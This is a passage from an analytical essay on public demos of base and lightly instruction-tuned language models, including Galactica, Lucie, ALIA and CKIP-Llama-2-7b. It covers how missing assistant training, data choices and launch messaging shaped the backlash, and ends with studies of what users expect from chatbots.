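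Meta's public claims were much bolder than these instructions. It advertised that Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) reports that LeCun tweeted on launch day that a user could type a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The website offered literature reviews, lecture notes and answers to questions. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reports that the site presented Galactica as a new way to find and work with human knowledge of the universe.

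The paper's abstract states that Galactica can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge, but its introduction says only that language models can "potentially" do so. The results were strong for the time but far from what LeCun's tweet implied. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest version got about four in five problems wrong, though its score of 20.4 per cent was more than twice that of PaLM, a Google model over four times its size.

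The demo also carried four disclaimers. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reported that the fine print under every output read "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text". The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quotes another notice, which began "NEVER FOLLOW ADVICE FROM A LANGUAGE MODEL". Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, later said all four were about hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Visitors therefore learned that the output might be false, but apparently not that the model still lacked a stage of training.

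### Galactica: the critics and the withdrawal

Scientists began posting bad results within hours. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked the model about subjects he knew and wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that some citations credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged 85 per cent of a generated encyclopedia article about him to be wrong.

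Other people tested whether Galactica would go along with nonsense. It wrote an article on the history of bears in space and another on a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Some of the output was racist. Gizmodo reported that Galactica responded to a request about linguistic prejudice with the false claim that Black people have no language of their own.

A base model's training helps to explain the article about glass. The model predicts the text likely to appear under a given title, and scientific articles rarely contradict their own titles. Two academics writing in The Conversation pointed to a related problem with the training data, since published papers lean towards certainty and positive results. Assistant training might have helped a little, as InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, but it could still accept a false premise.

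The site did refuse some queries, including "racism", "queer theory" and "AIDS", with a message that they had not passed the content filters. These refusals seem to have come from separate software on the website, not from the model. The filter blocked legitimate topics in medicine and social science but let through the article on eating glass.

Some of the best-known examples came from outside Meta's demo. The blog AI Weirdness gave Galactica unfinished sentences to complete. The model put the number of giraffes that had flown on a lunar mission at 28 and the number of New Horizons flybys of Pluto at 17, when there has been one. Meta had already closed the demo website, so the blogger used "galactica-base" from Hugging Face. Under Meta's naming, that is the model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a ninetieth the size of the largest. On a test of well-known equations reported in Taylor and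 colleagues' paper, it got 20.5 per cent right and the largest got 68.2 per cent. The blogger acknowledged that the model might be weaker than the demo's but found its answers similar to those other people had posted.

Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November, its third day online. In a public statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback and described the demo as "paused". The models stayed available to researchers. LeCun's tweet was less conciliatory: "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

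Most critics blamed Meta more than the model. The linguist Emily Bender called the behaviour "entirely predictable", because a language model has information only about which words go together. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology, told MIT Technology Review that people did not understand that such systems cannot work the way their promoters claim. AI Weirdness said the problem was Meta's claim that the model worked. An article in The Conversation argued that a tool is no use as an explainer if only an expert can check its summaries. Black argued that even a warning about hallucination would not be enough, because the text would get into real papers and mislead people.

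Meta's defenders replied that the critics were judging an experiment as if it were a product. A Meta spokesperson called Galactica a research experiment and "not a source of truth". LeCun compared it to a car's driving assistant, which is convenient but does not replace the driver. The Decoder added that researchers who could not use Galactica might turn to even less accurate general language models.

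Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, took a middle position in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). He praised the research but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also suspected that distrust of Meta had made the reaction worse. Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards that year and met little criticism. If Ng is right, some of the backlash was unrelated to how Meta had trained the model.

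### Galactica: the explanation a year later

Nobody in this dispute paid much attention to Galactica's lack of assistant training. The articles in MIT Technology Review, Vice, Ars Technica and The Decoder all call it a large language model, but none mentions that it lacked instruction tuning. Taylor gave that explanation in a November 2023 statement, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced and dated to exactly a year after the launch (Willison, 2023). Taylor wrote that the team had only eight people and was overstretched, and that it "lost situational awareness at launch by releasing demo of a base model without checks". By "checks", Taylor must have meant something other than the content filter, perhaps testing before the launch or a review of the outputs.

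Taylor also explained that the team ran the demo to learn what scientific questions people would ask, because those questions would be useful for instruction tuning and RLHF. Meta thus gave the public access to the base model partly to find out how to turn it into an assistant. The team had assumed good faith and thought it could share the model "warts and all", with the disclaimers, so that people could see what it could do. Taylor concedes that this did not work and that the team should have known better.

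Taylor's claim that journalists queried the model outside its domain is less convincing. It is true of the bears in space, but Black and the academics in The Conversation asked the kinds of question the model was supposed to handle. Black asked about familiar subjects, and the academics tried technical concepts from their own fields and found that Galactica mixed up the details of related algorithms.

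Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, also looked back on the launch that month, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She described a "low-key release" of a research project and said that people had suddenly developed "a product expectation". LeCun had promised a complete paper with references, so it is hard to blame the public for that expectation. Pineau did accept that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations and that the release had lacked a guide to responsible use. According to the same article, Galactica made things up less than other models because it was "fine-tuned on scientific literature". Taylor and colleagues' paper describes no such fine-tuning; Meta had used the literature for pretraining. Even a retrospective article could therefore leave readers with the wrong idea of how the model was trained.

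Galactica is an awkward example of a base model mistaken for an assistant. Visitors to the demo expected the research tool that Meta had advertised. They could not have expected something like ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, almost two weeks after the demo closed. ChatGPT also made up facts in a confident tone, yet it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. It had assistant training, but it also came from a different company, which had made different promises and acknowledged the weakness in its launch announcement. The two launches cannot show which difference mattered most.

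The episode changed how Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get it. When asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face".

### The Discord bot built on LLaMA

The form kept LLaMA private for only about a week after the release, until someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Alfredo Ortega, a security software engineer, then connected the leaked model to a bot on the chat service Discord. The original LLaMA models were base models. Ortega was running one of the smaller ones and planned to move to larger versions, such as the one with about 30 billion parameters.

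Meta had described LLaMA as a set of "foundational models" for research, but people on Discord encountered it as a chatbot, which Ortega called BasedGPT. The "Based" in the name is slang that Elon Musk had recently used for a planned rival to ChatGPT, and is unrelated to the term "base model". Users could message the bot much as they would ChatGPT, although Ortega warned that it could not hold a conversation and that they had to word their prompts carefully.

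Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* describes a reporter asking the chatbot who won the Second World War. The reply opened with the number 40,579,371, followed by two questions about whether the war was bloody and how long it lasted. It then contained the correct start and end dates, with a slightly wrong count of the days between them. This looks more like a base model treating the question as one line in a list of trivia than an inability to answer a simple question, which is how Vice presents it. The correct dates suggest that the model had learned a good deal about the war, and a worked example in the prompt might well have produced the right answer.

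The offensive replies have a different explanation. When one user asked the bot to complete the heading "Ethnicities of People, in Order from Worst to Best", it wrote a racist list because the user wanted one and it had no safety training to stop it. The bot also defended the use of a racial slur, and the article took its headline from that reply. But a base model can refuse harmful requests even without safety training. In the LessWrong experiment, a LLaMA base model often did so when the prompt labelled the reply as an assistant's. The text that a host puts around the user's message can therefore affect how offensive a base model seems.

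Vice's article correctly explains much of the bot's behaviour. It notes that the bot lacked the guardrails and "more human training" of ChatGPT, and that its replies probably did not represent how an official product would work. Some users liked the bot for that reason, and Ortega thought it more creative than ChatGPT. Ortega had also replaced the method Meta's code used to choose words, which had produced "a lot of nonsense and repeated words", so the replies depended partly on one hobbyist's settings. Meta answered that it had released LLaMA for research only and would investigate suspected violations of the licence. Meta had neither built nor approved the bot, but the headline described the model as Facebook's.

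### Mistral 7B

In September 2023, the French company Mistral released its first model, a base model called Mistral-7B-v0.1, by tweeting a download link. Mistral also published an Instruct version, which it called a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to fine-tune. Its announcement praised open models as a way to fight "censorship and bias" and presented the new model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had made safety a priority.

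Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions and the model's answers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* combined these with its own tests. The model gave instructions for killing a spouse and explained the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. However, it was inconsistent. It explained in seven steps how to attack a woman in the street, but when asked about beating one's wife, it refused and suggested a therapist.

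It is unclear which version the critics used. The article names Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the model in the download but does not state which model produced the answers. The Instruct version seems more likely, because the replies read like those of an assistant and because Mistral, after Röttger tweeted examples, added a notice to its release page that the Instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism". Neither point is conclusive. Base models can refuse requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that the next base version, Mistral-7B-v0.2, answered single questions fairly well without worked examples.

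Calling the model a "chatbot" in the headline was fair if the answers came from the Instruct version, and the case then involves a lightly tuned model without adequate safety training. If the answers came from the downloaded file, 404 Media had applied the word to a model that nobody had trained to chat. Either way, the article's complaint was that the model answered too well, so it did not mistake missing training for incompetence.

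Röttger's main criticism applies regardless of the version. Mistral's public announcements had not mentioned safety, so nobody could tell whether the company had tested for it. Röttger argued that if Mistral had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. The company did not immediately reply to 404 Media, and its visible response was the notice. It could not recall the file because copies were already spreading between users' computers.

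### Minerva-3B-base

The Italian model Minerva-3B-base had its training stage, "base", in its name. A research group at Sapienza University of Rome published it on Hugging Face in 2024 after pretraining it only on CulturaX, a large collection of web text. It had received no alignment or red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output). Visitors could nevertheless query it through Hugging Face's inference API, which runs models for people who have not downloaded them.

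In *Ethical issue(s)*, a public discussion on Minerva's model page, Hugging Face staff member giadap told the Minerva team that the model could produce racist and sexist text in Italian and that Hugging Face had reproduced the problem. The examples stayed private, so outsiders cannot judge how bad they were or how provocative the prompts had to be.

The Sapienza team replied that it knew of the risk, because this was a base version meant mainly for research. It had seen similar behaviour in other base models and did not think the problem was unique to Minerva. It also pointed out that Hugging Face hosts CulturaX. The team had added a warning adapted from BLOOM, an earlier open model, and asked how to make it clearer. Another participant suggested that the team should have solved the bias problem before releasing the model.

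The team's defence is plausible, but the team gave no figures to support it. The studies of safer pretraining also found that base models can differ greatly in safety. Other models may well share Minerva's fault, but Minerva could still show it more or less often than they do.

giadap did not dispute the point about other models and turned to practical steps. These were more accurate wording for the model card, a statement at the top that the model was for research, and a recommendation that the team switch off the inference API. Then giadap closed the discussion, which does not record whether the team followed the last piece of advice. A name ending in "base" and an account of the missing alignment had not settled the matter for Hugging Face while anyone could still query the model online. The group later released tuned versions of Minerva.

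### The launch of ALIA-40b

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced ALIA on 20 January 2025 at a government event. The main model, ALIA-40b, was still only a base model, and its pretraining was incomplete. The developers had trained it on 6.9 trillion of the 9.2 trillion tokens planned for the final version, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025).

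The official announcements gave little sign of this to a lay reader. Sánchez introduced "the foundational artificial intelligence (AI) model in Spanish". AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency, wrote in *ALIA is a pioneering initiative in the European Union* (2025) that the first models were available "for all users" on a government website. The notice also mentioned two pilot projects still in preparation, a chatbot at the tax agency and a tool for diagnosing heart failure, which a hurried reader could have taken for things ALIA could already do.

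The same afternoon, González (2025), in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'*, called ALIA "a system akin to the renowned ChatGPT, Gemini, or Copilot" and later "this chatbot". According to the headline, ALIA did not recognise Sánchez. The article adds only that it was not yet fully prepared to respond to certain queries.

González does not name the model behind those replies. If it was ALIA-40b, it was a base model, because no other version of it existed. But AESIA mentioned several "first models", and the developers had already built a smaller one with 7 billion parameters, so the reporter may have tried a different model. It would be strange if a 40-billion-parameter model trained on so much text from Spain did not know who the prime minister was. A smaller model, an unsuitable prompt or a fault in the website would each explain the failure at least as well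 as a gap in the larger model's knowledge, and there is not enough detail in the article to tell which was the cause.

The other half of the headline, that ALIA was "not safe", came from a warning about the website and had nothing to do with the language model. The warning told visitors not to enter confidential information because someone might steal it. Web browsers show this kind of message when a site lacks an encrypted connection, and the article itself explains that the site's https certificates were not active. The headline nevertheless attributed the warning to the AI, and the text introduced it as something "the tool itself warns".

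González also faulted the government for a delay of several months and wrote that ALIA needed significant improvements. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center published its notice the next day. In it, the center called ALIA-40b a foundational model and compared the training data to 17 million books, but did not mention that the model had no instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned version came only later.

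## Public incidents with research models given little assistant training

Lucie's developers had given it some instruction tuning before the French public began using it in January 2025, so it was no longer a plain base model. CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a Taiwanese research model that went online in October 2023 and named Xi Jinping as the country's leader, had also received some instruction tuning. Both cases still belong with Galactica and ALIA because people typed into a chat window what they would have typed to ChatGPT and judged the replies as the work of a finished product.

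A little tuning can make this mistake easier. When a base model responds to a question with five more questions, the user can see that something is odd. A lightly tuned model answers politely in full sentences and then stops, so nothing in its manner suggests that its training is incomplete. A user who gets a false answer will probably conclude that the model or its makers are stupid.

### Two days of Lucie

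Linagora, a French open-source software company, led the consortium behind Lucie. It opened the website lucie.chat to the public on Thursday 23 January 2025 for a trial that it expected to last a month, according to Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). It closed the site two days later.

In between, users posted the worst answers they could get. Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, a CNN report, quotes Lucie's description of cow's eggs, "also known as chicken's eggs", as edible eggs that cows produce and a healthy source of protein. Lucie also calculated 5 × (3 + 2) as 17 and gave the square root of a goat as one. Sugy (2025), in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, an article in the newspaper Le Figaro, adds that Lucie put the weight of the holes in a gruyère at 10 to 20 grams and would talk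 like Adolf Hitler if asked. According to *This Is Not The Way*, a blog post that reprints part of an article from The Times, Lucie credited King Herod with an important role in developing the atomic bomb. It also agreed with a user who suggested that Dougal, the dog from a children's television programme, had won the 2017 French presidential election.

Several of these were trick questions, and nobody counted how often Lucie handled ordinary requests well. But the sum was an ordinary request, and Sugy reports that Lucie also gave nonsensical answers to other very simple additions and multiplications.

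According to *This Is Not The Way* (2025), Lucie's developers had said that it would bring "trustworthiness, fairness and accountability" to generative AI and compete with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Its logo was a woman's face inspired by Marianne, the symbol of the French republic, and by the actress Scarlett Johansson. Linagora said her blue, white and red shawl showed "her sovereign French personality". Users joked about these ambitions. One wrote that Donald Trump and the US had something to worry about, and another that Lucie was not even as good as the first versions of ChatGPT.

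The education ministry's "éduscol Lettres" account on X announced that the first version of Lucie was open to the public and should be adapted for education during 2025. The Times turned this into a report that French schools would use the chatbot that year. The developers told Le Figaro that the ministry was not yet part of the project, although the government had instructed Linagora to concentrate on educational uses. Sugy thinks this confusion made people judge the errors more harshly, because it seemed that Lucie would be talking to all of France's pupils within months.

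### "Raw model" or partly tuned model

Linagora's apology described Lucie in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Le Bonbon quotes the company as calling it a "raw model" with "minimal settings". "Raw" is another word for a base model, which has had no instruction phase. But in the passage that Sugy quotes, Linagora admits that it knew the instruction phase was only partial and wrongly thought it could open the platform anyway.

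The admission of partial tuning is the more accurate of the two. Linagora released a tuned model, Lucie-7B-Instruct, along with the base model. This is the version most likely to have run on lucie.chat, though the press reports do not confirm it. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct*, the developers tuned it on synthetic instructions from ChatGPT and Google's Gemma, plus a small set of prompts about Lucie itself.

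| Data for the first Lucie-7B-Instruct | Language | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Gemma | English | 195,167 |
| Alpaca-cleaned | English | 51,604 |
| Alpaca-cleaned-fr | French | 51,655 |
| Wildchat, French part | French | 26,436 |
| Prompts about OpenLLM and Lucie | Both | 480 |

These add up to about 325,000 examples, less than a quarter of what version 1.1 later received. About three quarters were in English, although the card describes the model as optimised for French. The number alone doesn't prove that the tuning was inadequate, since InstructGPT's instruction tuning used far fewer examples. But OpenAI then added preference training, while the Lucie card leaves methods such as DPO and RLHF for later and doesn't mention safety training. In *Lucie 7B* (Lorré, 2025), a set of slides that a Linagora research director presented that March, the results page for the tuned model is headed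 "Instruction Tuning (the start…)".

The answers also look like those of a tuned model. In a talk, *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, Lucie developer Hunter (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that answers a question about France's capital with an advertisement for French lessons. Lucie's critics, by contrast, complained about direct replies with the wrong content. Linagora probably meant "raw" loosely, as "unfinished", but anyone who took it in its technical sense would have looked for the wrong cause of the errors.

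In the Lucie paper, which came out in March, Gouvert and colleagues give a third description, presenting their tuned versions as demonstrations of the base model in use. This description is fair, but visitors to lucie.chat in January did not have it. Linagora acknowledged in its apology that it should have told users about the model's limits to avoid creating needless expectations.

The company also offered a weaker excuse. According to Sugy's summary, it argued that Lucie was more limited than the big American firms' chatbots because it had access only to French, open-source data. The restriction to open data did limit what the team could collect. But the claim about French was wrong, unless the newspaper misreported it, because Lorré gives the final pretraining mix as 33 per cent French, 33 per cent English and 15 per cent computer code.

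### Which of Lucie's failures more tuning would have fixed

Linagora's admission suggests that a complete instruction phase would have prevented the failed launch. More instruction training could plausibly have corrected some of the answers, but it is doubtful that it would have corrected all of them.

Ignoring the brackets in 5 × (3 + 2) gives Lucie's answer of 17, because 5 × 3 + 2 = 17. If that is where the number came from, Lucie was already responding to the sum as a request, so more practice in following requests would not have helped much, though practice in arithmetic probably would have. The developers warned in the model card that they had not optimised the model for mathematics. Version 1.1, with mathematics added to its tuning data, did much better on school problems. Lorré's plans for future work include letting the model pass calculations to a calculator.

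In the exchanges about the cow's eggs, the cheese holes, the goat and the Dougal election, the user also supplied a false premise and Lucie accepted it. The reply about eggs is mostly a correct description of chicken's eggs, but it attributes them to cows, so the model had relevant knowledge and did not use it to correct the question. Instruction tuning may even encourage this. If nearly all the questions in the training data make sense, a model learns to answer every question as asked and gets little practice in objecting.

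Preference training can teach a model to point out a false premise in a question if the people comparing answers choose the ones that do so, but it doesn't work reliably. InstructGPT had this training and still explained why people should eat socks after meditating. A fully tuned Lucie would probably have been fooled by fewer trick questions, but users looking for embarrassing answers would still have found some.

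The answer about Herod's bomb is harder to assess because The Times does not report the question. A leading question could have prompted the connection, or the model could have invented it unprompted. InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 suggests that further training would have made such inventions less common.

The Hitler imitation is the clearest case of missing safety training. A request to talk like someone is an instruction, so more instruction tuning would have made the model better at following it. To handle the request with care, the model would have needed examples of when to decline and how to play a historical figure without producing propaganda.

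Linagora's later model, Luciole, received more assistant training. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes two rounds of tuning, the first on examples with written-out reasoning and the second on examples without it, followed by DPO. The tuning data covered mathematics, science, programming and general chat. Luciole also has a different base model from its predecessor, so even if it answered the question about cow's eggs perfectly, that would not show how much of the improvement came from tuning.

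### CKIP-Llama-2-7b and the wrong national day

The Taiwanese case looks similar but had a different cause. CKIP (Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing) is a laboratory at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. A researcher there put a test version of CKIP-Llama-2-7b online on Friday 6 October 2023, and it was offline by Monday.

Users had asked the model simple questions about their country. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), it answered "Who is our country's leader?" with "The country's president Xi Jinping". Taiwan's president at the time was Tsai Ing-wen. The model gave the national day as 1 October, China's national day, instead of 10 October. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) reports that the model also named China's national anthem and described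 its own nationality as Chinese. It reportedly answered questions about the constitution by referring to China's.

Ting and Chung (2023) report in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* that Academia Sinica distanced itself from the model. It said that CKIP-Llama-2-7b was not an official product but a partial result of individual researchers' work, and that nobody had intended it as a Taiwanese ChatGPT. The aim was to make Meta's Llama 2 better at processing traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. One application was generating analyses of people and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge added that the model's designers had not anticipated questions about the anthem, the national day and the constitution, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations".

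The point about the intended use is reasonable, since a tool for historians of the Ming dynasty does not need to be able to name the president. But "hallucination" is a poor description of these answers. A model that was making things up would probably have given unrelated errors, whereas this one gave China's leader, national day and anthem, all of which would have been correct answers in Beijing.

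### Where the Chinese answers came from

Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, explained that the researcher had converted data from simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, into traditional characters. Conversion doesn't change what the text says, so a sentence about "our country's" leader that someone in China wrote about Xi Jinping is still about him in traditional characters. A model that learns from enough of these sentences will give his name a high probability after a question like the one the users asked.

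Others traced the problem to different stages of training. Lee Yuh-jye, also of Academia Sinica, attributed it to Chinese web content that the chatbot had taken in through Llama 2 (Taipei Times, 2023). Kun-Lin Hsieh, an information technology expert quoted by Radio Free Asia, pointed to a dataset from the Beijing company Stardust AI and to other dialogue material in simplified characters. Academia Sinica listed Wikipedia in traditional Chinese, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project, a collection of instruction data.

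The model's account of its own origins suggests that its answers came from the dialogue and instruction data. When asked who had made it, it replied that Fudan University's language laboratory and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had developed it together, and that its "birthday" was 2023. First-person introductions like this are common in chatbot training conversations but rare on ordinary web pages. Lucie's developers had dealt with this problem by filtering out synthetic examples in which the assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT, Gemma or Llama, and by adding their 480 prompts about OpenLLM and Lucie. Whoever prepared the data for CKIP-Llama-2-7b seems to have missed at least some of these introductions.

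The models that CKIP-Llama-2-7b was built on may also have contributed. Radio Free Asia reports that it was based partly on Llama 2 and partly on Atom-7b, a version of Llama 2 with additional training in Chinese. The available accounts are not detailed enough to determine how much of the problem came from the earlier training and how much from the data that the researcher added.

CKIP-Llama-2-7b was lightly tuned, since it was trained on instruction data and none of the reports mentions preference or safety training. Calling it unaligned doesn't explain its answers, though, because it understood the questions and answered them directly. Further tuning on the same kind of data would have taught it to name Xi Jinping more reliably. Preference training with Taiwanese judges might have corrected its answers about the leader and the national day, but only for topics that somebody thought to include.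 The project needed text written from a Taiwanese point of view and a few obvious test questions before the launch.

Fan Yun, a lawmaker from Taiwan's ruling party, called the episode "an information security issue and an issue of cognitive warfare". Taiwanese politicians use the second phrase for Chinese efforts to influence how people in Taiwan think. If Fan meant that someone in China had planted the answers, nothing in Liao's explanation supports it, since he described a researcher who took a shortcut in a hurry. The charge is more convincing as a warning about data, because text that the Chinese state has written or curated does get into language models' training data and can make their answers more favourable to the Chinese government, even if nobody aimed it at a particular model.

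China's state media also used the answers. Global Times' *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023) noted that Taiwanese outlets had boasted of a new, independently developed product. The headline presents the output as a kind of confession. Fan and Global Times drew opposite lessons from the model, but both gave its replies more political weight than a few days of testing on converted text could support.

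Liao promised an audit mechanism to prevent a repeat and acknowledged that data in traditional Chinese are important in their own right. Such an audit could have caught the problem in minutes, because the questions that embarrassed the academy were among the first a Taiwanese user would think to ask.

### Alpaca, BgGPT and Kumru

Stanford University's Alpaca was an early example of a lightly tuned research model with a public chat demo. In March 2023, researchers there tuned the smallest LLaMA base model, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 instructions and answers they had generated with an OpenAI model, and did no preference training. They took the demo down about a week later, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

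Stanford had been more open about Alpaca's limits than Linagora later was about Lucie's. The researchers restricted Alpaca to academic research because they had not built adequate safety measures, and their announcement included an example of the model giving Dar es Salaam, instead of Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania. A critic who found another wrong capital was therefore reporting a kind of error the developers had already disclosed. After the demo ended, a cleaned copy of Alpaca's data and its French counterpart supplied almost a third of the examples for the first Lucie-7B-Instruct.

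People mocked BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, within hours of its public launch as a chatbot in March 2024. INSAIT, a state-backed research institute in Sofia, had built it by further training Mistral-7B on Bulgarian text and then instruction-tuning it. People similarly mocked Kumru, a Turkish model, in October 2025. The company VNGRS had pretrained it from scratch for Turkish and then instruction-tuned it.

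BgGPT and Kumru therefore can't be excused as only base models. Both are small compared with the assistants people measure them against, and their developers had far less text in Bulgarian or Turkish than exists in English. A wrong answer is at least as likely to come from weak knowledge as from missing assistant training. To find out which is responsible, someone would have to put the same questions to a larger model with similar tuning, or to the same model with better tuning.

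### Public money and national pride

Lucie's failure reached the French parliament within two weeks. On 4 February 2025, the National Assembly published a written question from Lionel Tivoli, a member of the opposition party Rassemblement National. In the question, titled *Intelligence artificielle*, Tivoli calls Lucie a waste of public money and cites its failure at elementary calculations. He asks whether the government will review how it selects and funds such projects and whether it will end its partnerships with the company. He also treats the launch as proof that France and Europe trail the US and China, and contrasts it with an American plan to invest $500 billion in AI.

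One lightly tuned model with about 7 billion parameters is weak evidence for a judgment about AI in Europe as a whole. Lorré's slides put the OpenLLM-France project's budget at €10.5 million over two years. Guy and The Times omit that figure and say instead that Lucie had support from France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan. The project's budget is about one five-thousandth of that. A reader who saw only the larger number could easily have overestimated what France spent on Lucie.

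Another member of the same party, Sabatou, blamed the programmers' politics in *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*. He accepts that the ordinary errors were normal for a test and that Lucie was in no worse a state than its predecessors at the same stage. But he objects that it defended communism and its totalitarian regimes, and claims that programmers had written these biases into its code. This is a misattribution, because a language model's opinions come from its training data and from what the user asks, not from code its developers write. Lucie's data could have given it a political slant, including one passed on by the ChatGPT answers it learned from. But it also imitated Hitler on request, which suggests a tendency to go along with any user more than a left-wing bias.

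Sabatou's question also shows how blame spreads to a project's sponsors. He names the French state, the research organisation CNRS and the University of Paris 1 as supporters, and turns a complaint about a chatbot into a complaint about bias in public research. Laurent Alexandre, a businessman and commentator, called Lucie a "national disgrace", which would make little sense if a private company had run the failed test.

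After a publicly supported model failed in a similarly embarrassing way in Taiwan, the AI expert Tsai Ming-shun urged the government to invest more in language models and datasets, Radio Free Asia reports. He thought too little had been spent, unlike Tivoli, one of Lucie's critics in parliament, who objected that the public money for Lucie had gone to the wrong people.

A model can provoke a backlash without state backing. Meta withdrew Galactica on its third day without any government involvement, and Kumru came from a private company. State sponsorship clearly gave critics further grounds for complaint and someone to hold responsible, although two questions from one opposition party don't show what the French public thought. Sponsorship also raised expectations beforehand, because the ministry's post connected an unfinished research model with schools. ALIA had a similar problem when the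 Spanish government's announcement mentioned a tax chatbot that did not exist yet.

The French state did not abandon the project, and the card for Luciole still lists funding from France 2030. The government's plans for chatbots have also grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu pledged €655 million for AI in June 2026, including one "sovereign" assistant for about a million state employees. Those employees would use the assistant for their work, so its makers could not defend it as a research project.

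### Demos as a source of training data

Research teams keep opening these models to everyone before they are ready partly because they need users to supply data and test the models. Linagora said in its apology that the test version was also meant to enrich Lucie through the "collection of instruction data". Meta had wanted scientists' questions from the Galactica demo for the same purpose. According to Liao, the Taiwanese researcher put an incompletely tested program online and asked everyone to help test it, mainly to save time. Stanford also asked users of the Alpaca demo to report worrying behaviour.

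Hunter explains that instruction and preference data is hard to get any other way. It is even less open than pretraining data, and even less of it is in French. A team needs fewer examples than for pretraining, but they have to be better and in a specific format, and human annotation is expensive. A team can have another language model write the examples, as Lucie's did, but its own model then inherits the other model's biases. The team also becomes dependent on a foreign company's product, which defeats much of the purpose of a sovereign model. Hunter expects that building sovereign data for this stage will take time.

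The less instruction data a small team has, the more it gains from opening a chat window to the public, and the worse its model will look when it does. Visitors to lucie.chat were in effect helping to supply a missing stage of training, but most of them thought they were trying a French rival to ChatGPT. This may not have been a very good way to collect data. People who come to mock a chatbot ask about cow's eggs and the square root of a goat. Such questions are useful for teaching a model to reject false premises, but developers learn little from them about what a teacher or a student would want from it.

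In March 2025, less than seven weeks after Linagora closed lucie.chat, Lorré still listed an "open test platform to get community feedbacks" among the next steps, to be followed by reinforcement learning. Hunter drew a lesson about communication, advising anyone building a French foundation model to warn the world that they are not making a French ChatGPT.

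## Studies of what users expect and whom they blame

Hunter's advice assumes that a warning would change how people judge a new model. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption in experiments on what people expect from AI systems, how describing a system beforehand affects their judgment of it, and how far blame for a failure spreads.

None of these experiments used a base model. In two studies, participants typed to language models tuned to follow requests. In another, they chatted with a hidden person posing as a bot, and in a fourth they used an email program with scripted errors. In the largest project, they only read news stories. The results show what people expect from a chatbot and how they react to disappointment, but no participant saw a model respond to a question with more questions, as a base model can.

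### What people think they are typing to

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without AI expertise tend to write prompts as if they were instructing another person. Its participants struggled even though OpenAI had tuned the model, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions. Prompting a base model this way should work even less well. A person asked for a story knows that somebody wants one, but GPT-3 could respond with more writing assignments. A user who imagines a person at the other end will probably conclude that this person isn't listening or isn't very bright.

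Even specialists were confused about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002. The model belonged to the InstructGPT series, so many people assumed it had gone through the reinforcement learning that Ouyang and colleagues describe. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, explains that OpenAI had instruction-tuned the model without reinforcement learning, using responses written by people and model outputs that labellers had given the top score of 7 out of 7.

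The post's author had spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected, even though OpenAI had already mentioned the different method in a side note to a blog post. If people who study language models can blame the wrong stage of training for months while the right information is public, a visitor to lucie.chat had little chance of working out the cause from a few bad answers.

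Other users think of a language model as a search engine. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied 16 people who used language models to get help with software. One of them thought that "it works same as a search engine". Another typed keywords from the task, had trouble getting a relevant answer and went through several rounds of clarification. Only two participants got the output they wanted by breaking the task into steps and describing it as a process. Nothing in the text box showed the others that they were doing anything wrong. One participant found it easy to choose words because the model was "accepting anything I typed".

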